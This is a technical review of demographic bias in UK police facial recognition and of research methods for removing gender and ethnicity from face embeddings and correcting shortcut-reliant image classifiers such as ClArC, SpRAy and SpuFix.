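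However, the result comes from a test similar to Cognitec's, and Cognitec's algorithm had also looked nearly perfect at finding people in good photographs. The result also applies only at suitable settings. The Home Office's second *Summary* (2025), on the Idemia test, says that the evidence will inform the recommended settings but that police can consider changes to them "as a matter of operational policy". Police could therefore still change the settings, which is how the old fix was undone. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights sent the Home Secretary a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), asking whether police had to stay within the unbiased settings and whether they were still using the old algorithm outside a pilot.

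The public record does not clearly answer the second question. In February, a minister's written answer, *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2026), said that operational testing would take place in the coming months. The inspectorate published its report on these searches in November. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says that inspectors found continuing bias in the algorithm, including a greater tendency to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That fits Cognitec's algorithm better than one with no false positives in testing. But neither this account nor CaraComp's names the algorithm, so they do not establish whether Idemia's was in routine use by then.

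The evidence about the threshold is better. CaraComp, citing the inspection, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The share had been 56% before the threshold went up and 14% afterwards. The figures may not cover exactly the same searches, but 74% would be hard to explain if the stricter threshold were back in use.

The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human checks. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed corroboration, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match. Some users submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Bias in the candidate list matters more if the people reading it are less sceptical than the official account assumes.

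The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspection report, proposes legislation and an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could require police to keep a threshold they would prefer to lower, though the proposals still lack detail.

### What internal analysis could have added

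Outside testing showed that Cognitec's software performed poorly on Black women but did not identify the cause. Skin tone alone is a poor explanation, because at a threshold of 0.8 the false positive identification rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian volunteers, men had the higher rate, although that difference could be due to chance.

In the laboratory's figures, the FPIR for Black women at a threshold of 0.8 lies between the rates for white women at 0.7 and 0.75, and at 0.85 it lies between the rates for white women at 0.75 and 0.8. It is as though the software gave pairs of different Black women similarity scores 0.05 to 0.1 higher than pairs of different white women. The software seldom mistook a Black man for somebody else, but at 0.9 it missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database, the highest share of any group. These look like separate faults,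 and raising a single threshold for everyone reduces false matches but increases misses.

If the network represents faces as embeddings, someone with access to it could also have checked whether those of different Black women lie unusually close together, and then looked for the reason. The network might rely on hairstyle, which could be tested by changing the hair in otherwise identical photographs or ablating the components that respond to it. Or the training data might have contained too few Black women for the network to learn what distinguishes them. The first fault would call for training on different people with the same hairstyle, and the second for more photographs of Black women generally. Researchers have also tried deleting gender and ethnicity from embeddings, but that would be a cruder response and might remove information that helps to tell people apart.

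There is no evidence that such an analysis would have produced a better repair than retraining on broader data, which worked well for Microsoft without any published diagnosis. Its clearest advantage would have been over raising the match threshold, because a change that moved different people's embeddings apart while keeping those of the same person together could have reduced false matches without losing correct ones. The Home Office sought the same result by buying another vendor's model, which did not require knowing what was wrong with the old one.

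## Removing gender and ethnicity from face embeddings

Face recognition networks are trained only to tell people apart, but their embeddings contain much more than identity. *Beyond Identity* (2020) tested two publicly available kinds of face embedding for 113 attributes, and a classifier could predict up to 74 of them accurately. The easiest to predict included hairstyles, beards and accessories, which a recognition system should ignore. Researchers have since tried many ways of removing gender and ethnicity while keeping the embedding useful for recognition. Except for one analysis of commercial algorithms, the work described here concerns public and research models.

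### What a template reveals

In *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition*, Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020) probed FaceNet, a public model that turns a face into 128 numbers. They trained four standard classifiers on its embeddings of ColorFeret, a collection of photographs taken under controlled conditions. The best classifiers identified gender 97% of the time, race 89% and age group 57%. On Adience, a collection of everyday photographs, the best classifier identified gender 85% of the time.

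Commercial face recognition algorithms also use gender and race information for matching, as Howard, Sirotin and colleagues found in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020). They had no access to the algorithms' networks, so they compared the similarity scores that five algorithms produced across 333 people. All five gave higher scores to pairs of strangers who shared a gender and race. A commercial iris recognition algorithm showed no such effect.

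### Privacy and equal error rates

Removing gender and ethnicity from face embeddings is meant to protect privacy and make error rates more equal. Anyone who steals a database of templates can infer things people never disclosed, including their ethnic origin, which European law treats as especially sensitive. Error rates become unequal when a system gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group, because it then wrongly matches people in that group more often, as happened to Black women in the UK police tests.

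A network can equalise error rates between women and men without hiding gender, or hide gender from a linear probe without equalising error rates. Suppose it puts women in one cluster and men in another, with both equally spread out. The error rates can be equal, yet anyone can read gender from a template. Now suppose the two clusters share a centre, but the women lie closer together. A linear probe, which can only draw a flat boundary, does little better than guessing gender, but the system mistakes women for one another more often than it mistakes men for one another.

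If gender were removed completely, women's and men's templates would have exactly the same distribution. Two random women would then be as likely to score above the threshold as two random men, so false matches would be equally common in both groups. Missed matches could still differ, because they depend on how much one person's template changes between photographs.

### Negative face recognition, step by step

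Terhörst and colleagues proposed storing a description of what a face is *not* like. Their system enrols a person in four steps:

1. FaceNet turns the photograph into 128 numbers.
2. A second network expands these to 4,096 numbers.
3. The system replaces each number with a label from 1 to $k$, according to whether it is low, middling or high (for $k=3$).
4. It replaces each label with a different one, chosen at random, and stores the result.

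When the person returns, the system runs only the first three steps on the new photograph and compares the result with the stored template. A stored label never equals the original, so two lists from the same person should differ at almost every position, and more differences mean a better match.

Let $d$ be the share of labels that differ between two photographs before step 4. Where the labels agree, the stored label is certain to disagree with the new one. Where they differ, the stored label equals the new one by chance with probability $1/(k-1)$. The expected disagreement is therefore

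$$1 - \frac{d}{k-1}$$

With $k=3$, two photographs of one person that differ in 20% of labels give a disagreement of 90%. Two strangers with unrelated labels differ in about 67% of them, which gives a disagreement of 67%. The expansion to 4,096 numbers is meant to control the randomness. If the labels are independent, the random replacement moves a stranger's score by about 0.6 percentage points (one standard deviation), compared with about 5 points for a template of 64 labels.

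On ColorFeret, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common) rose from 1.97% to 3.18%. Terhörst and colleagues measured privacy by the suppression rate, the fall in a classifier's accuracy as a share of its original accuracy. They retrained each classifier on the protected templates, as a determined attacker would.

| Classifier | Gender accuracy before | Suppression rate | Implied accuracy after |
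|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93% | 22.2% | 73% |
| Logistic regression | 96% | 6.9% | 89% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97% | 5.5% | 92% |
| Support vector machine | 97% | 4.5% | 92% |

The suppression rates were mostly two to four times those of earlier methods that added noise. But the bottom rows matter most because an attacker can choose the classifier, and the classifiers in those rows could still easily predict gender. With four labels instead of three, the support vector machine's suppression rate rose only to 7.4%, and the equal error rate rose to 4.15%.

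Negative face recognition obscures the whole template without locating gender in it, so it is not an interpretability-driven edit. An earlier method, incremental variable elimination, is closer to one. It ranks the numbers in an embedding by how much they help a set of decision trees predict gender, then deletes the most helpful ones.

### Recovering gender from protected templates

*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) tested two other methods with good reported results. PFRNet trains a network to split each embedding into an identity part and a gender part, and keeps the identity part. PE-MIU cuts the embedding into blocks and shuffles them. Across all dataset pairings, standard classifiers predicted gender with an average accuracy of about 71% for PFRNet and 57% for PE-MIU, where guessing would give 50%.

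The researchers' own attack averaged about 80% for PFRNet and 89% for PE-MIU. It worked because a protected template must still support recognition, so faces that were similar before protection must stay similar afterwards. People with similar faces usually share a gender. A method can scramble the template enough to defeat a standard classifier while leaving these similarities intact.

The attack worked even though the attacker's photographs always came from a different dataset. The tests covered only gender and two methods, neither of them negative face recognition. But the same weakness could affect any method that preserves similarities between different people, and later tests of other systems also found leaks. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) reports that attributes such as gender and age can still be recovered from templates made by privacy-preserving recognition systems.

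Osorio-Roig and colleagues suggest encrypting templates so that they can be compared without decryption. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025), encryption reduced the prediction of gender, age and ethnicity to chance with little loss of recognition accuracy, while other forms of protection all leaked. Encryption helps with privacy but leaves the underlying embedding unchanged, so its unequal error rates remain and anyone with the key can still read gender from it.

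### Whether removal must harm recognition

A template that determines who someone is also determines their gender, because each person has one gender in these datasets. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) states this argument formally. If identity is fully recoverable from a template, no uncertainty about gender remains, so the template and gender cannot be statistically independent.

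The argument is sound, but it assumes an attacker who can look up everyone's identity. Someone with the passport register, for example, can use a passport number to find its holder's gender. But if the numbers are random, studying some people's numbers doesn't help to guess anyone else's gender. Identity and gender are separable in this practical sense, and iris recognition comes close to this separation in how it scores strangers. Gender is harder to separate from identity in face templates because some of the facial features that distinguish people also differ between women and men.

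Howard and colleagues tried to measure how much removing gender and race information weakens an algorithm's ability to distinguish genuine matches from strangers. They broke each commercial algorithm's table of scores into 333 patterns, of which 14 on average grouped people by gender and race. Demographic grouping accounted for about 10% of the variation in scores. When they rebuilt the table without those patterns, strangers of the same gender and race no longer scored so much higher than other strangers, but the gap between the scores of strangers and genuine matches also narrowed. They considered this loss modest, but it could be larger in practice because each score was an average over dozens of comparisons, which hides the noise in a single one. The method also edits a finished table of scores, so it does not work on a new face.

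Öztürk and colleagues ran a more practical test on embeddings from ArcFace, a widely used training method. They trained their own removal method and ten earlier ones on one collection of faces and tested them on others. They judged each method by the strongest of four kinds of classifier, all trained after the removal and tested on people who were not in their training data.

The paper's results show that a weak probe can make an attribute look removed when it is still there. LEACE removes everything that a linear classifier could use to predict an attribute. It lowered a linear probe's accuracy on gender from 65% to 48%, but a nonlinear probe's accuracy stayed at 96%. A classifier used to train a removal method can mislead in a similar way. In one version of the paper's own method, the accuracy of the classifier used in training fell to 52% or less, while a new classifier still reached at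 least 62%.

They also included two controls that ignored gender. One kept only the directions along which embeddings vary most, and the other kept only randomly chosen numbers from the embedding. Over most of the range of leakage, these controls matched or beat four of the earlier methods, including incremental variable elimination, at nearly every setting. Much of those methods' apparent success may therefore have come from making the template smaller, and little from identifying which parts of it encoded gender.

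Targeting helped when the aim was to remove nearly all the information. With gender prediction at 52.5% or below, the controls found at most 5% of genuine matches, the best earlier method found 76.7%, and TEMPER found 82.4%. The loss of genuine matches is not fixed, since a better method has already reduced it. Removal also brought the groups' false-match rates closer together, but it increased the number of missed matches.

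Removing demographic information may reduce recognition accuracy less for other biometrics. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) applied the same kinds of method to voices and reduced gender prediction from 86.1% to 52.1% in one speaker recognition model, with little effect on its equal error rate. For gait, the best result was a reduction in gender prediction from 70.4% to 58%.

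### Sparse autoencoders on face templates

Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, looked for readable features inside face templates by training sparse autoencoders on about 17 million templates from each of four face recognition models. Each autoencoder represented a template with a handful of active features out of 8,192. To find a feature for "bald", they used CLIP to pick 1,024 images that fitted the description and 1,024 that did not, and looked for features active mostly in the first set. They then added some of that feature's direction to a template and used another network to turn the edited template back into a picture.

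The edits worked on faces from datasets the autoencoders were not trained on, and they did little damage to recognition. On a standard test set, the rate of missed matches started between 0.2% and 0.3%, and even the most disruptive direction raised it by at most 0.50 percentage points. But the test was easy, with a threshold that accepted one in every hundred pairs of strangers as a match.

Ethnicity was harder to change than appearance. When the method pushed each edit to its strongest effect, templates edited for glasses and baldness had a similarity of about 0.9 to the originals, where 1 means no change. The "East Asian" edit had a weaker effect, yet similarity fell to 0.76. This fits the view that ethnicity is more closely tied to identity than glasses are.

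Todorov and colleagues strengthened attributes but did not test removing them. They warn that moving the other way along a direction may not produce the opposite concept. They also did not compare the visible effect of their chosen directions with that of random ones, or run a new probe on edited templates. The earlier failures suggest that a privacy claim would need at least that probe.

### Removing gender from CLIP

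CLIP does not have to recognise individuals, so the argument about identity is weaker here. Searching for images of people with blond hair does not obviously require information about gender. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this information from the embeddings of a public CLIP model. They picked the 16 sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed most between pictures of men and women, combined them into a single gender direction, and subtracted that direction from every image embedding.

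The test used hair-colour searches in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. The fairness measure was how far the mix of men and women in the top 500 results differed from the mix in the collection, with zero meaning no difference. The performance measure was a ranking score for the worst-served group, where 0.5 is chance.

| Edit | Gender imbalance in results | Worst-group ranking score |
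|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Subtract the combined gender direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| Subtract an ordinary concept direction | 0.146 | 0.754 |
| Remove the 16 features directly | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Remove 16 features chosen by a linear probe | 0.260 | 0.521 |

Using the combined direction preserved performance on the hair-colour task but reduced gender imbalance only modestly, from 0.114 to 0.079. In a collection split evenly between men and women, that would be a change from results that are about 73% one gender to about 70%. Removing the features directly nearly destroyed performance on the task. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that a feature for "man" also represents a human being, including hair, so deleting it removes information the task needs. The combined direction subtracts "woman" from "man", which cancels what the two have in common.

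The method also reduced imbalance on a second collection, FairFace, from 0.130 to 0.048. The researchers reported no control with random features. They chose features separately for each collection, using half of it and testing on the other half, so they did not test whether the features transfer between collections. Transfer matters because a rival method, which edits the search text, did slightly better than theirs on CelebA, at 0.071, but raised the imbalance to 0.340 on FairFace, where the queries were different.

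In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for gender in individual attention heads, the parallel units that move information between parts of an image. They used a larger public CLIP model to sort 25,416 photographs from the FACET dataset into 42 jobs. The model labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors.

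CLIP's output is a sum of contributions from its attention heads and other parts, so the researchers could compare each head's contribution with CLIP's embeddings of words for genders and jobs. They selected four of the 384 heads and replaced each one's output with its average over all the images. The association between gender and predicted job, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. Ablating random heads from the same layers left the association at 0.381 on average.

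The comparison with random heads is useful, but it slightly favors the chosen heads. The researchers tried up to 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that most reduced bias on the same images they used for the final test. They did not optimize the random sets this way. Still, the reduction was more than nine times the standard deviation among the random sets, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain all of it. Nobody has yet tested the four heads on a second dataset.

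Ablation mostly moved the errors around. The model correctly labelled 30% of female doctors, up from 13%, but its accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points. Ablating age heads found by a similar search had almost no overall effect and slightly increased age bias among guards, the job with the largest age gap. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a diagnostic tool and do not propose it as a fix.

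### Retraining for equal error rates

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, left demographic information in the embedding and tried to reduce the errors directly. They trained research models from scratch on 1.3 million photographs balanced across four ethnic groups. Standard training pulls each photograph's embedding towards a central point for that person. They added a penalty that also pushes the embedding away from those of the ten most similar other people of the same ethnicity in each training batch, because such pairs cause false matches.

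An index measured inequality in false matches, where 0 means all groups have the same rate and 1 means all the errors fall on one group. The three test collections were separate from the training data.

| Test collection | Smaller network, before and after | Larger network, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RFW | 0.64 → 0.58 | 0.88 → 0.64 |
| BFW | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.64 → 0.34 |
| VGGFace2 | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.87 → 0.80 |

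The "before" figures come from models trained on the same balanced data, so balanced data alone had not solved the problem. In all six cases, inequality fell and the share of genuine matches found rose slightly. The RFW figures are fragile, though, because the published values fit a total of only about 11 false matches. A single false match falling in a different group would produce the smaller network's improvement. VGGFace2 allows far more comparisons, and the gains there were small.

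Retraining avoided the loss of accuracy that removal causes. On IJB-C, a hard benchmark that Öztürk and colleagues also used, the smaller network found 91.4% of genuine matches, up from 90.9%. TEMPER found 82.4% at a looser threshold. But fairness training can also fail on new data. On RFW, a rival method called MixFairFace had found more genuine matches than standard training, yet on IJB-C it found only 73.4%.

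Retraining a system already in use changes every embedding, so the operator has to enrol everyone again, whereas a removal method can convert the templates already in the database. Retraining also doesn't protect privacy by itself, because the new penalty doesn't discourage the network from encoding ethnicity.

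## Correcting classifiers that rely on watermarks, graffiti and skin patches

A copyright tag in a photo of a horse has nothing to do with the horse, so an engineer should be able to make a classifier ignore the tag without harming its recognition of horses. Gender is harder to remove from a face embedding because it is closely tied to identity. Researchers have tried to remove the influence of irrelevant cues like the tag from research models and a few public ones, but not from production systems. Finding these cues and removing their influence without removing anything useful have both proved difficult.

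### Finding shortcuts by clustering attribution maps

An attribution map explains a single prediction, and ImageNet has over a million training images. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the maps so that people need to look at only a few of them:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class.
2. Measure how similar the maps are and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
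3. Use the links to place the maps in a space with few dimensions, where closely linked maps lie close together.
4. Group the maps into clusters and look at some images from each.

SpRAy exposed a horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag by clustering its relevance maps, which show the parts of each image that influenced the label. If a classifier recognises every horse by its body, the maps vary gradually. A tight, separate cluster suggests that the classifier labels some images on other evidence. In one cluster of horse pictures, the maps highlighted the tag instead of the animal.

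In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) applied an extended version to VGG-16, a public classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They scored each class by how cleanly its maps fell into separate clusters, so that people could start with the most suspicious classes. They found stray marks and objects, often called artefacts: a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters printed across cartons, a grey border around mountain bikes and mannequin heads above stoles.

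When the researchers checked classes by hand, a high score was a good sign of a shortcut, but a low score did not rule one out. The most distinct cluster did not always reveal the shortcut either, so a person still has to decide which evidence is legitimate. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third showed that the network was relying on men's bare torsos.

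Looking for outliers among the activations takes much less work than clustering explanations, but Anders and colleagues found that it fails. They pasted a small grey patch onto a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a training set. An outlier test that perfectly identified images with a planted backdoor did no better than chance at finding the patched ones. They think this is because a shortcut of this kind appears alongside real evidence for the class, so the affected images do not stand out.

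Researchers already knew about the colourful band-aids in ISIC 2019, the skin-photograph collection described earlier, so they did not need SpRAy to find them. They did not yet know how to stop a classifier from using the band-aids.

### Adding the artefact everywhere or projecting it out

Anders and colleagues proposed two repairs under the name Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. Both can start from a concept direction for the artefact.

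The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to images of all classes, or its direction to their activations, and then trains the network further. Once watermarks appear in images of every class, they no longer help to predict "carton".

The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no further training. It inserts a step into the network that resets the artefact's direction to its usual value on clean images:

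$$h' = h - (v \cdot h - m)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $v$ is the concept direction scaled to length one, and $m$ is the average of $v \cdot h$ over clean images. The subtraction described in the first section is the special case where $m$ is zero.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a photograph of a mole with a band-aid gives $h = (2, 3)$. The fitted direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the clean average is $m = 1.0$. The photograph's value along the direction is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$, which is 2.6 too high. The edit therefore gives

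$$h' = (2, 3) - 2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.44, 0.92)$$

The value along $v$ is now exactly 1.0, so the edit has reset the artefact. But if later layers use the first activation to measure a legitimate feature, such as the mole's irregular border, that measurement has fallen from 2 to 0.44.

The cause may be an error in the fitted direction. If the band-aid affects only the second activation, the correct direction is $(0, 1)$, and projecting along it would have left the first activation at 2. The fitted direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match, and this error is enough for the edit to remove 78% of the legitimate feature.

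P-ClArC can also distort the activations of clean images, because it assumes that they all have about the same value along $v$. For example, if a photograph without a band-aid has activations $(3, 0)$, its value along $v$ is 1.8, so the edit changes the activations to $(2.52, -0.64)$.

### What the first tests showed

To test A-ClArC, Anders and colleagues trained VGG-16 further on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the method, then pasted an artefact onto every validation image. When the artefact was a jigsaw puzzle's cutting pattern, accuracy collapsed in the network trained without A-ClArC, while the network trained with it got about half the images right. A-ClArC also clearly helped with the Chinese characters. It had little to correct with the garbage-truck watermark, which barely affected either network's accuracy even though SpRAy had found a real pattern in the maps.

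For the band-aids, the team trained a research model on ISIC 2019 to 82% accuracy and applied P-ClArC. They tested the correction by adding the band-aid direction to the activations of every image, and did not test it on photographs from another clinic. At one late layer, this addition lowered the average probability of the correct label from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of a harmless mole from 0.51 to 0.94. P-ClArC returned both almost to their original values.

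This is weak evidence of a repair, because P-ClArC cancels whatever someone adds along $v$, whether or not $v$ represents band-aids. Anders and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they checked attribution maps of unaltered photographs, in which the emphasis moved from the band-aids to the moles. The maps suggest that $v$ does represent band-aids, but they don't show how many diagnoses would improve.

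A test on natural data went less well. Another research model labelled faces in the Adience collection as male or female with 94% accuracy, partly by relying on shirt collars. Applying P-ClArC at a late layer corrected 8.4% of the errors on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it also turned 0.4% of the correct answers on men and 0.9% of those on women into errors. Overall accuracy fell because the model had far more correct answers than errors to begin with. The researchers had fitted the direction only on pictures of men, because few women in the collection wore collars. The direction seems to have captured uncovered ears as well, and in one picture of a woman the edit suppressed a pearl necklace.

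Anders and colleagues do not expect projection to make a network generalise better, since the network gets no chance to learn a replacement for the lost feature. They recommend it for estimating how well a model would do without the shortcut, which is useful for auditing but a more modest purpose than repairing a model for use.

The right layer also depends on the artefact. Simple marks such as the grey border were easiest to isolate in early layers, and mannequin heads in later ones. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), automates the choice for a related kind of edit that changes a layer's weights. The engineer supplies an image with the artefact and a cleaned copy, and the edit makes the layer respond to the original as it already responds to the copy. To choose the layer, the method gradually blends one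 image into the other and estimates where an edit would most influence the output. Yang and colleagues report that one cleaned image can be enough. Making that image is easier for a watermark in a corner than for a band-aid that covers skin.

### Penalising sensitivity to the artefact

*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2024) changed both how the direction is fitted and how the network is corrected. Directions fitted with a linear classifier can deviate from the concept's true direction, so the paper used the correlation between the activations and the artefact label instead. For a yes-or-no label, this amounts to the average activation with the artefact minus the average without it. In VGG-16, the resulting directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change in activations that the artefact caused, while directions from linear classifiers and similar methods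 stayed below 0.6.

Their correction, RR-ClArC (for "right reason"), leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty during ten further rounds of training:

$$L = \left(\nabla f(h) \cdot v\right)^2$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, and the term in brackets is the same kind of sensitivity that Kim and colleagues measured for stripes. The penalty is zero when a small step along $v$ leaves the output unchanged. The layers before this point stay frozen, so the direction that represents the artefact cannot change while the later layers adapt.

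If everything after the chosen layer is linear and the penalty reaches zero, the output depends only on the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$, which is the same information that projection leaves. A tilted direction therefore still harms the model. The advantage is that the later layers can learn to use the remaining information better, and the engineer can weaken the penalty if it harms performance too much.

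Dreyer and colleagues inserted most of their artefacts themselves. They brightened hand X-rays, stamped the time onto ImageNet photographs and hid a nearly invisible message in the pixel values of ISIC images. The only natural artefact was the visible collar in CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour and people with visible collars are less often blond. Each pair in the table gives accuracy on the clean test set, then on images with the artefact.

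| Data and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, VGG-16 | 76.2% / 34.9% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 81.8% / 56.8% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 78.5% / 71.2% |
| ISIC, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2% / 62.9% | 19.7% / 29.6% | 78.7% / 75.6% |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7% / 82.8% | 56.6% / 60.8% | 93.6% / 92.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8% / 58.3% | 96.5% / 64.4% | 95.8% / 75.3% |
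| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6% / 58.3% | 96.8% / 55.0% | 92.0% / 77.6% |

RR-ClArC improved accuracy on images with the artefact in every row of the results table, while P-ClArC was erratic and sometimes ruined the network. For EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC, RR-ClArC raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points on images with the artefact but lowered it by 5.5 on clean ones, so overall accuracy would rise only if the artefact appeared in more than about 30% of images.

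Right for the Right Reasons, an older method that penalises reliance on marked regions of the image, came within two points of RR-ClArC on the CelebA collars with all three networks. Its main weakness was artefacts spread over the whole image, such as brightness, because they leave no region to mark. RR-ClArC's clearest advantages therefore came from artefacts that the researchers had inserted.

RR-ClArC can also act on one class at a time. A timestamp should not count as evidence for a tench (a fish), but the shapes of digits help the model recognise a digital clock. Both older ClArC methods lowered accuracy on clocks and similar classes. When Dreyer and colleagues applied the penalty only to "tench", the model kept its accuracy on those classes.

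### Correcting only when the artefact is present

Another way to limit overcorrection is to leave most images uncorrected. In *Reactive Model Correction*, also from 2024, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues point out that a horse classifier may rely on the striped hurdles in show-jumping pictures. Suppressing stripes would help with horses but remove the best evidence for a zebra. In their reactive version of P-ClArC, the network first processes the image as usual. Depending on the setting, the projection then runs only if a detector finds the artefact, only if the network predicts a class linked to it, or only if both conditions hold.

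They first measured how badly P-ClArC's assumption about clean images fails. In a research model trained on ISIC, clean photographs varied considerably along the direction for bright reflections, and pale skin or white patches produced high values. The best direction, which they fitted on pairs of images with and without an added reflection, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the change the reflection caused in each image. In the two-activation example, even a similarity of 0.8 caused serious damage.

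The main test used band-aids, skin markings and reflections, artefacts that occur naturally in ISIC. Bareeva and colleagues measured accuracy on clean photographs, then made a second test set by pasting a reflection onto every image.

| Network and test images | Uncorrected | Always project | Project if artefact detected | Project if linked class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 83.3% |
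| ResNet-18, pasted reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 46.2% | 59.5% |
| VGG-16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| VGG-16, pasted reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, pasted reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 59.8% | 65.7% |

Applying the projection to every image lowered scores on clean photographs by 16 to 34 points. Applying it only when the detector found an artefact avoided nearly all of that loss, but did little for the pasted reflections and made ResNet-18 slightly worse. Using the predicted class to decide when to project worked better on the pasted images, raising scores by 8 to 28 points. The detector sometimes misses an artefact, and when it finds one, the projection can still damage legitimate features in that image. Reactive correction limits how many images a bad direction harms, but does not improve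 the direction.

The results on real photographs with natural artefacts are much less informative. All the accuracies are consistent with a test set of 56 images, in which each image changes accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. With both conditions applied, VGG-16 rose from 78.6% to 83.9% and ResNet-18 stayed at 80.4%, while EfficientNet-B0 fell from 83.9% to 58.9%. A fall does not prove that the edit failed, because natural artefacts usually indicate the correct label. A fair test would need images of malignant moles with band-aids, which the collection lacks.

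Removing several directions at once does more damage. On a set of computer-generated birds with ten planted artefacts, always projecting out all ten reduced accuracy on clean images from about 90% to between 4% and 11%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Using both conditions kept accuracy between 83% and 93%. This matters for any network with more than one shortcut, and SpRAy's results on ImageNet suggest that many networks have several.

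### Three repairs for freight cars

In ImageNet, freight cars are often covered in graffiti, so classifiers treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues documented this and other naturally occurring shortcuts in ImageNet in 2023 and proposed a repair called SpuFix. It analyses all the training images of a class to find shortcuts and reduce their influence.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a repair that starts from a single image. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a public vision transformer, then traced which features contributed most to the model's prediction of "freight car". Near the end of the network, the features that contributed most were for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers switched off the graffiti feature, which is a narrower change than pruning whole neurons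 or channels. They made similar edits for six other classes with known shortcuts.

The test compared images of the real object with images that contained only the shortcut, such as graffiti without a freight car. It measured the chance that a random image of the object scores higher for the class than a random image of the shortcut alone. Ablating a feature found in one image raised this chance from 85.4% to 90.4%, about four-fifths of the improvement from SpuFix, which reached 91.7%. However, training the autoencoders beforehand took far more than one image. Both repairs lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by only 0.1 points, to 84.8%. The scores appear to be averages over all seven classes, so they don't show how much the freight-car class itself improved.

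This test is more relevant than adding a direction to activations, because it checks whether graffiti alone still triggers the wrong answer. It does not cover the opposite failure, where the network misses a freight car because the car has no graffiti.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, repair a classifier with counterfactuals, which are generated pictures that show what an image would look like if one thing about it were different. Their freight-car model is a research classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, built on the public image model DINOv3. The procedure has five steps:

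1. Approximate the classifier using a small number of features from a public sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features.
2. Push one of these features to the highest or lowest value it takes in real images, and generate a picture from the result.
3. Run the real classifier on the picture. Count the feature only if the answer changes and the picture really shows the intended change in that feature.
4. Show a person pairs of pictures from before and after, and ask whether the feature is real evidence or a shortcut.
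5. Add pictures in which only the shortcut changed to the training data, with their original labels, and train the classifier further.

Step 3 matters because changes that work inside the network often stop working when tried in a picture. In a similar task with fireboats and lifeboats, one feature appeared to change 309 answers, but only four of those changes held up in the check.

For freight cars, the most influential feature was part of the car body, which is legitimate evidence. Rail tracks came second and graffiti third. Nobody had reported the tracks as a shortcut before, and the generated pictures showed that the classifier could label an empty track as a freight car. Someone checking only for graffiti would have missed the tracks, which influenced this classifier more.

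Bender and colleagues then repaired the reliance on tracks, not graffiti, so their result is not directly comparable with the other two.

| Repair | Shortcut | What it needs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpuFix | Graffiti and six others | All training images of the class | 85.4% | 91.7% |
| Ablating a sparse feature | Graffiti and six others | One image per class and trained autoencoders | 85.4% | 90.4% |
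| Retraining on counterfactuals | Rail tracks | An image generator, a sparse autoencoder and a person's judgement | 96.4% | 97.2% |

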